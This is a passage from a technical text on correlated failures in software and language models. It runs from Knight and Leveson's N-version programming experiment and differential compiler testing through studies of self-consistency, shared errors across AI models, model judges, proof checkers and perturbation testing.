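The critics also thought that a problem specified in six pages was too small to allow much diversity. The specification for UCLA's latest experiment was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it described only what the program should do, while UCLA's also prescribed algorithms and data structures. UCLA's report acknowledged that part of its specification had left programmers too little choice. The reply is convincing on this point, because prescribing algorithms and data structures makes programs more alike.

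Joseph objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that such software needs more, but the students had already tested their programs, and the 200 cases only screened out unsuitable ones. A longer screening would have removed some of the faults they wanted to study. They also cited an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. The people who design tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

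The two groups also disagreed about whether to count shared faults or coincident failures. The UCLA group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance, and took this as evidence that separately written versions rarely share errors. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares only the versions' outputs. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. The UCLA group had not tested whether its versions failed independently.

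A further experiment provided the best answer to the charge of poor method. A NASA-led group that included Kelly took 20 programs that students at four universities had developed by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.006 and a set of three at 0.0002, so three versions were again much better than one.

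In the debate over their experiment, Knight and Leveson claimed only that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate the reliability of N-version programming. They did not claim that the technique fails to work.

### Testing two programs against each other

Shared faults also affect a popular way of testing software. Working out the right answer for thousands of test inputs is slow and expensive, so some engineers proposed writing two versions of a program, running both on many inputs, and investigating only the disagreements. They would treat every output on which the versions agreed as correct.

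Knight and Leveson's data suggest that comparing the results of two versions would usually catch most failures. Averaged over all pairs, when one version failed on an input, the other also failed on it only about 2% of the time. A comparison would therefore expose about 98% of failures, or more if two versions that failed on the same input sometimes produced different results.

The 2% matters more than it seems, because engineers correct the faults that the test exposes. Suppose they had compared versions 8 and 20, and the two gave the same wrong results on the 323 inputs where both failed. The comparison would expose the other 613 failures of version 20, and once the engineers had fixed the faults behind them, the two programs would agree on all million inputs and both be wrong on 323.

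Running both versions in service would not catch errors that they share. Testing them against each other removes faults that only one version has, and those are the faults that a voter could have dealt with later. Engineers who use the same two programs first to test each other and then to check each other in operation therefore can't expect the full benefit from both uses. They need answers from another source for at least a small sample of inputs.

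### Comparing compilers to find bugs

Comparing outputs without known answers is much safer when nobody treats agreement as proof. Software engineers use comparison this way to find errors in compilers, which translate human-readable code into processor instructions. They give the same input to several programs that should produce the same result, a method called differential testing.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A script translates each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares a number that summarizes the final values of the program's variables. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently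 produced wrong code.

A disagreement proves an error only if the random program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation, such as dividing by zero, whose result it doesn't define, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. It leaves compilers a choice on another 52 points. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these cases while still generating varied programs.

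One of the bugs was in a version of the compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux. When this version compiled a short program that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, the program's result was yes. Testers often compare a compiler with itself at different optimization levels, which control how much the compiler changes code to make it run faster. That comparison would have missed this bug because the answer was wrong at every level, but a comparison with an unrelated compiler could reveal it.

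Yang and colleagues knew of Knight and Leveson's results but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs affect a stage that works on an internal form of the program, and each compiler has its own internal form. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two versions failed, even if the outputs differed, whereas Yang and colleagues were looking for identical wrong outputs. Two different bugs would rarely produce the same wrong summary number. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they would not have noticed an error that all their compilers shared.

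Testers would miss such an error, but it would not mislead anyone into thinking that a compiler was correct, because a tester who sees agreement just moves on to the next random program. When compilers disagree, someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

Recent tools work in much the same way. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, used a language model to turn functions from real projects into more than half a million small, self-contained pieces of C. Their tool, LegoFuzz, joins these into larger programs. The pieces revealed no bugs on their own, but the combinations led to 66 bug reports for GCC and its main rival, LLVM. In 30 of these, the compiler had silently produced wrong code. The other 36 were crashes, which a tester can notice without any comparison. When compilers disagreed, the researchers reduced the program to a minimal example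 and decided by hand which compiler was at fault. One GCC bug had survived years of testing, since at least 2006.

*RVISmith* (2025) studied compilers for a family of vector instructions. Comparisons between compilers and between optimization levels could detect every new bug. Rewriting a program in an equivalent form, with the same compiler and setting, revealed only four, all crashes. *GapForge* (2026) compared optimization levels and found 12 failures in GCC and LLVM, including four cases of silently wrong code.

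### AI agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Paying several teams was always a major obstacle to N-version programming. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write files, run code and correct its own errors, and it can produce a version much more cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students.

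The researchers used the original specification, 15 sample inputs and the function for comparing numbers. Five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers wrote a new reference program in Python and ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs.

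| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| *z* | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Average failures for a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

Using different languages did not make the programs fail independently. If failures had been independent within each language, there would have been about 24 coincident failures in Python, 5 in Rust and 3 in Pascal, but each language had 419. Many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, and so did many pairs from different agent systems.

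Most of these failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) contains them all. A program with this fault would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

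Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from places where the specification is hard to follow or ambiguous. The angle conditions are clearly ambiguous. A programmer can measure either the angle inside a corner or the one outside it, and the choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. With the limited-precision comparison, the two methods sometimes give different answers in borderline cases, and programs that used the outside angle failed because the reference used the inside one. The circle mistake, by contrast, is better described as a shared error in a difficult piece of geometry, because the specification calls for a test of whether the points fit inside a circle and the programs tested something else.

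### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting within each group reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The improvement is real, but the averages overstate what a typical user would see. One program accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The others average about 173 each, so much of the gain comes from outvoting one bad program.

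The published figures fit a simple pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three would contain at least two of those programs 31% of the time and fail on all 419 inputs, while other groups would hardly ever fail. This would give an average of 131 failures per group, which matches the reported result. The benefit of voting therefore depends mostly on which programs are in the group, rather than being similar for every group.

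This also explains why voting helped the agents less than it would have helped the students, although the agents had only a third as many coincident failures. In 1986 most of the shared failures affected two, three or four of the 27 programs, so a majority of three randomly chosen programs would usually still be right. In 2026 far fewer inputs caused failures, but each made more than a third of the programs fail. The benefit of voting therefore depends on both the number of coincident failures and how many programs share each one.

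Choosing a better source would have helped more than voting, since none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed on any input. But a user would have needed the reference program, or something like it, to know this.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The agents' shared failures mostly concern one kind of geometry, so it is useful to test a wider range of problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three styles of instruction, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest permitted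 input.

They checked whether each pair of programs failed independently. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, they should share an average of *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures by chance. For example, two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures on average, so sharing both would suggest correlation. An average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain on the ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on the edge cases.

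Nogueira and colleagues counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, which rose to 0.90 with a vote of three and 0.91 with a vote of five. The gain was less than half what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. A vote of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Even asking for an unconventional solution did little to stop the programs from failing together.

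No combination did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one when they make the same mistake, so adding them may make the combined result worse.

The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same basic mistake. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs used only overall properties such as the grid's size. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, had found different faults that caused failures on the same inputs. Neither reading the code nor comparing failures is therefore enough to establish how much two programs have in common.

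### Limits of the experiments

All these studies of failure rates depend on a reference to decide which outputs are correct. If every student program and the reference program had shared a fault, Knight and Leveson would have counted the wrong output as correct. They point out that this would only strengthen their conclusion, since the true number of coincident failures would be higher. An ambiguous specification can instead inflate the count, because if several programs follow a reasonable reading that the reference doesn't, researchers will count a shared interpretation as a shared error.

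None of the designs can detect a mistake in the requirements. If the specification had set the wrong radius for deciding that an object is a threat, every program could have followed it perfectly, matched the reference on a million inputs and still launched an interceptor at the wrong object.

The 1986 experiment and its 2026 repetition also used the same small problem, which involves a lot of geometry and limited-precision comparisons. Another problem might have more or fewer such sources of error. The contest problems cover a wider range, but the researchers removed those that were very easy or very hard for most models. This makes differences between programs easier to study, but the figure of 65.9% therefore does not apply to programming tasks in general.

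Random inputs create a similar difficulty. Knight and Leveson drew theirs from a range that Boeing staff considered realistic, and estimated that a million unusual radar events might correspond to 20 years of use. If the inputs that made several versions fail were more common in service than in the test, the system would fail more often, even with the same programs.

Running twice as many inputs would make *z* about 1.4 times as large without making the programs any more alike, so a large *z* does not measure how much harm the correlation does. The share of failures that voting fails to catch is more useful to an engineer, and it depends on which versions are in the group.

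The results for AI-written programs may also change quickly. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they can't separate the effect of a model from chance. Nogueira and colleagues generated several but left out the largest models, partly because of cost. In their data, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but programs from the same model still tended to fail together.

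The two AI studies compare a vote with the individual programs in it, but not with other uses of the same effort. A team with the budget for three versions could instead write one and spend the rest on testing, review or a mathematical proof. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for the last option when they tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's latest development version, the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

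## Experiments comparing the answers of AI models

Most people ask a language model for a single answer, such as a date, a diagnosis or a legal opinion, which they can't test by running it on a million inputs, as a researcher can with a program. They can still ask the same model again or ask a different one. If the answer is a mathematical proof, they can also use a program to check every step.

### Asking one model many times

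To measure self-consistency, the user asks a model the same question perhaps 50 times, with its temperature (which controls how often it picks less probable tokens) set above zero. A script then takes only the final answer from each response and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Grouping is easy for multiple-choice letters, but with free text another language model often has to decide whether two phrases match. The self-consistency score is the size of the largest group divided by the number of responses.

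Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2022 to make models more accurate. They argued that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers, so the most common answer should be right more often than the answer from a single attempt. Developers have since begun to use the level of agreement to decide whether to trust an answer. A vote picks the right answer if it is more common than any particular wrong one, but a user who trusts every answer with 80% agreement needs nearly all of those answers to be right.

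*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this second use on 265,000 answers. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and collected 50 answers to each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

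Ding's rank correlations between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. A rank correlation is 0 if two orderings are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. Because answers here are only right or wrong, even a measure that separated them perfectly would reach at most about 0.87. The lowest and highest correlations correspond very roughly to AUROCs of 0.6 and 0.85, so agreement always helped predict correctness, but sometimes very little.

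Agreement among answers was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. In 77% of the science trials, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and when it reached the same level of agreement, it was wrong only 36% of the time. On 28% of the science questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got high agreement on a wrong answer, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

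The participants had not recorded the exact version of each model, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 science questions with recorded versions. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent. Some of its agreement depended little on the content of the answers, since its most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions when Ding shuffled the options.

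Agreement was more useful for deciding how many answers to collect. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed used 60% fewer answers without making the majority answer less accurate. But sending low-agreement questions to a larger model didn't help. This arrangement was right at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1 mini alone, because the larger model was no better at the difficult questions.

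### Newer models make fewer errors

GPT-4.1 is an old model and, unlike newer reasoning models, does not work through a problem at length before answering. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on the multiple-choice admission test for American law schools. Each model answered 1,037 questions from past tests, five times each.

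A vote among five answers corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 first-answer errors and introduced no new ones. At most 10 of the 28 can therefore have recurred in all five answers, which doesn't fit Ku's conclusion that the best models' few errors usually recur every time, so that a vote can't correct them. For Claude Opus 4, the vote corrected 13 of about 30 errors and introduced 4. These gains look small, at less than two percentage points of accuracy, but GPT-5 had fewer than three points left to gain.

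The counts also show that agreement among GPT-5's answers was a good sign that they were correct. All five answers matched on about 962 questions, and at most 10 of those answers, or 1%, were wrong. On the other 75 questions, the first answer was wrong at least 24% of the time. These past tests may have been in the models' training data, although the models did about as well on a newer 77-question test that could not have been.

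Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 questions from professional finance exams and a set of calculations based on financial tables. They measured whether each model gave the same answer when they repeated a question, reworded it, translated it or changed it in other ways. The original answer was wrong in 2,014 of the resulting 23,170 cases. In 60% of those 2,014 cases, consistency was at least 80%, the usual threshold for accepting an answer.

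That figure is less bad than it seems, because the models' answers were highly consistent in almost 90% of all cases, whether they were right or wrong. Accepting only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The table compares this result with those from the other two studies. The last column for the GPT-4.1 models is derived from their overall accuracy.

| Models and questions | Share of cases with high agreement | Wrong when agreement is high | Wrong when agreement is lower |
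|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, science | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 77% | 48% | about 65% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 90% | 5.8% | 34% |
| GPT-5, law school admission | 93% | at most 1% | at least 24% |

High agreement means at least 80% in the first three rows and five identical answers in the last. In every row, answers with high agreement are more often right, but they are still wrong 1% to 48% of the time, depending on the row. Much of this variation comes from how hard the questions are for the model. A user who sees high agreement can't tell which row applies without checking a sample of the answers against a reference.

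### Errors that never vary

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal an error it makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The researchers asked models from several developers trivia and science questions, and collected each model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 sampled answers meant the same thing.

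Errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer in models with more parameters. Self-consistent errors were about as common in the largest models as in the smallest, or slightly more so. Repeating a question catches only the errors that vary, so if this pattern holds generally, repetition will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings. It detected varying errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but on self-consistent errors its AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance. This result follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. The model's answers agree perfectly in every such case, so no right answer can look more consistent. Right answers that vary a little are rated more likely to be wrong than the errors are, which can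 push the AUROC below 0.5.

Methods that did not depend on repetition also had limited success. Asking the model to judge its own answer gave AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors. A small classifier that used the model's internal activity as input did better, but it needed examples that people or programs had already marked as right or wrong.

### Different models, same wrong answer

A second model is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using published answers from two large leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

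On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would match one third of the time. On a second leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

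Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A second model from a different company may therefore repeat the first one's errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

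Counting how often two models agree overall would not measure this well, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the observed agreement *a* with the agreement *e* expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

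If the models are right with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and each question has four options, then

*e* = *r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)/3.

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, *e* is 0.813. The independent pair in the earlier probability example agreed on 81.3% of questions, so its κ is 0. The correlated pair agreed on 89.6%, so its κ is (0.896 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.44.

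Goel and colleagues refine this measure by using the probability that a model gives to each option, not only the option it chooses. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%. The models choose different answers, but the refined measure reflects that their probabilities are almost identical. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same group, and found that κ rose with accuracy.

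### Why the figures may overstate shared errors

Both studies assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, Sydney will attract more wrong answers than Perth, even when people answer independently. Questions also vary in difficulty, which was enough to make programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why accurate models are more alike. Whatever the cause, a user who relies on agreement will miss the errors that models share.

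Mistakes in the answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and all the models answer those 30 correctly. Two weak models are both wrong on 300 other questions and choose the same option on 100 of them. The researcher counts 330 shared failures, with the same answer in 130, or 39%. Two strong models are both wrong on only 30 other questions and choose the same option on 10, so the researcher counts 60 shared failures, with the same answer in 40, or 67%. The strong models seem much more alike, although both pairs chose the same option on a third of the questions they really got wrong.

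A faulty key could therefore account for part of the rise in similarity among accurate models. Ding found signs of this problem in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models. All four models' answers differed from the key on 6 of 46 science questions, and on at least one of these they all chose the same option. Either all four made the same mistake or the key was wrong, and an expert would have to check the question to decide.

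The same comparison suggests that newer models still share errors, though the samples are small. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected from how often each model picks each letter. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 6 of 12, which could more easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues had much more data on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 4,264 cases that both models answered, both were wrong on 282, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. They conclude that comparing models does not detect these errors, which is true if the wrong answers match. But judging by the models' error rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each model's errors were not shared, and a comparison would flag those. Shared errors may be more or less common among newer models.

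### Forecasts with a shared outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for correlated errors in AI models' predictions of real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a yes answer to each of 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

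This measure produces high correlations even between forecasters whose forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two people each write down random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, without reading the questions. Both will usually be too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The figure of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models forecast in similar ways.

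Spiro's other results are better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. All three were also much less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users. The models are older, and their training data may have included the outcomes of some questions, but Spiro got similar correlations after removing the questions where this seemed most likely.

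### What a second model can still catch

Comparing two models can reveal some errors even if the models share many others. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the same wrong answer every time. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues reported, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and their models answered in their own words, which allows many more ways to be wrong.

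The second model doesn't even have to write an answer. In the method that Gorbett and Jana call cross-model perplexity, it reads the first model's answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*_T, the score is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T)/*T*).

The score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives to the answer's tokens, so an answer it considers unlikely gets a high score. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.02 and the year were a single token, the score would be 50, compared with 1.25 for a probability of 0.8.

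Gorbett and Jana tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The AUROC averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of small models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They also compared several checks on other benchmarks, using pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. One of these benchmarks was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the models answered with and without a passage to consult.

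| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Let the second model answer and compare | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model's answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing two full answers worked best on three of the four tests, but it takes more computation because the second model has to write its own answer. The method's advantage was largest on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, but in some of those pairs the second model was right 90% of the time and the first only 24%. A user who can run the better model would do better to use its answers than to compare them with the worse model's.

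Cross-model perplexity is most attractive for checking every answer with little computation. On MMLU, the second model didn't need to be stronger, and one of the best pairs was two models of the same size from different developers. But the method fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a passage, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. The method can also penalize a correct answer for unusual wording. In every pair, the checking model was at least as accurate as the one it checked, so the results don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

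Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied cases in which repeating a question to the same model doesn't reveal an error. They tested five models of similar size on ten tasks that called for long answers, and measured how similar a model's answers were to each other and to the other models' answers. A large gap between the two measures means that the model's answers agree with each other but not with those of the other models. When a model's own answers hardly varied, they differed more from the other models' answers if they were wrong than if they were right. Adding the gap to the usual measure of variation helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

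This is compatible with the evidence that models share errors. A comparison is useful if models agree less often on wrong answers than on right ones, even if they agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Suppose a model is perfectly consistent on 1,000 questions and wrong on 100 of them, and a second model agrees with 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The comparison then flags 45 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so nearly half of the flagged answers are wrong. Asking the first model again would have caught none of these errors. But 60 errors remain among the 915 answers on which the models agree.

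Tan and colleagues also improved their classifier by giving it the internal activity of a second model reading the first model's answer. When the training and test questions came from different sets, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Even a second model with less than half as many parameters as the first brought some improvement.

### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to mark the answers of another. Without an answer key, the judging model tends to mark an answer as right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for the others. Each judge scored less accurate models too high because it marked shared errors as correct, and this effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. It scored more accurate models too low because it marked their right answers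 as wrong on questions that it got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of other models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers didn't vary similarity while holding everything else constant, so this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

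A reference answer makes the judge's task easier. Zhang and colleagues cite a finance study by Michael Krumdick and colleagues in which judges without one agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), the judge used marking criteria based on answers by legal experts. It ranked 15 models in nearly the same order as experts who marked answers without knowing which model wrote them. This supports using such a judge to choose between models, but it is weaker evidence about single answers, because a judge can make many mistakes and still rank the models correctly if the mistakes affect them all equally.

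In the Colombian results, models whose free-text answers were more relevant to the question also tended to be less correct. About half of the laws and rulings the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist. A judge that rewards an answer for addressing the question would miss these errors, but anyone with access to the legal texts could find them by looking up the citations.

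Checking the reasoning is harder than checking the answer. A judge that can solve a problem may see the correct result and overlook an invalid step, such as a pupil cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. To test whether a judge follows the argument, researchers need to give it both valid arguments and invalid ones with correct conclusions. A judge that marks both kinds as sound is only checking the answer.

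Ku trained a copy of a small model to score the original model's reasoning on law school admission questions, using official explanations of why each of the five options was right or wrong. The reasoning earned one point for each option it assessed correctly and another if it gave the official reason for that option. On 77 new questions, the checker read five attempts at each and picked the one it scored highest. It chose the right answer 49 times, compared with 43 for a majority vote and 40 for the first attempt.

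The checker was right on nine questions that the vote got wrong, and the totals imply that the reverse happened on three. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the advantage over voting may be luck. The result does illustrate how a checker can choose a carefully reasoned answer that only one or two of the five attempts reached, which a vote cannot do. But Ku measured only whether the final answers were right, so the test doesn't show whether the checker would reject bad reasoning behind a right answer.

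### Proof checkers

For mathematics, a user can replace the judge with a proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq. A person or a language model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. Its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they were or how many wrong attempts came first.

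A proof checker can also serve as the second machine. Two language models may have learned the same misconception from the same textbooks, but a proof checker hasn't learned anything from text. If a model cites a nonexistent theorem with a plausible name, a second model might accept it, but the checker can't find the theorem and rejects the proof. The checker's task is also much easier than the model's, since it only has to apply the rules, while the model may have to search for a long time through ideas that fail.

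The checker itself may contain a programming error. Its designers reduce this risk by leaving the final check to a small core program, called the kernel, which people can inspect thoroughly. A user can also run the proof through a separately written kernel. The two kernels might still share an error, as programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but they would both accept a false theorem only if its proof happened to rely on that error.

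If a proof checker's kernel is sound, any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. Rejection does not show that the theorem is false, because the proof may have only a small gap that a mathematician could quickly fill. The checker almost never misses an invalid proof, but it raises many false alarms about arguments that are essentially right. Agreement between models has the opposite pattern of errors.

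The checker can't test whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Suppose a shop wants proof that its software never sells more items than it has in stock. A programmer writes the theorem that the stock minus the number sold is never less than zero, using natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up). In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is therefore true whatever the software does. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the software could still sell five items when the shop has only three.

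Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem about every even prime number greater than 2 is true no matter what it claims, because there are no such numbers. A theorem may also depend on assumptions about the world. A proof that a bridge can carry a certain load might be logically valid but assume the wrong strength for the steel. If a language model writes both the formal statement and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the checker will not detect it.

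Somebody therefore has to check the statement by other means. Two people can translate the same requirement into formal language separately and use the checker to try to prove their versions equivalent. If it can't, one of them may have misread the requirement, although a successful proof does not rule out a shared misreading. The programmer can also remove a condition that ought to matter and see whether the proof still works. For example, the stock theorem should fail without the condition that the shop never sells more than it has. If the checker still accepts it, the theorem does not express what the shop wanted.

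## Experiments that change the problem slightly

A programmer can test a formal theorem by removing a condition that ought to matter, and a user can similarly test a program's answer to an ordinary question by changing the question. Suppose a word problem says that Anna has 12 apples and buys 5 more, and a program answers 17. The answer should still be 17 if Anna becomes Maria or the text adds that it was raining, and a program that gives a different answer is too sensitive to irrelevant details. If Anna buys 6 apples instead, the answer should be 18, and if the text no longer says how many she buys, the problem has no answer. A program that still answers 17 in either of these cases is not responding to a change that matters.

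A user needs some tests in which the answer should change and some in which it should stay the same. A program that always prints 17 will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same, and a program that prints random numbers will pass nearly every test in which it should change. The user also needs to know how the right answer responds to each change, because a tiny change in the problem sometimes changes the answer enormously.

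### Unstable problems

Take the equations

*x* + *y* = 2,
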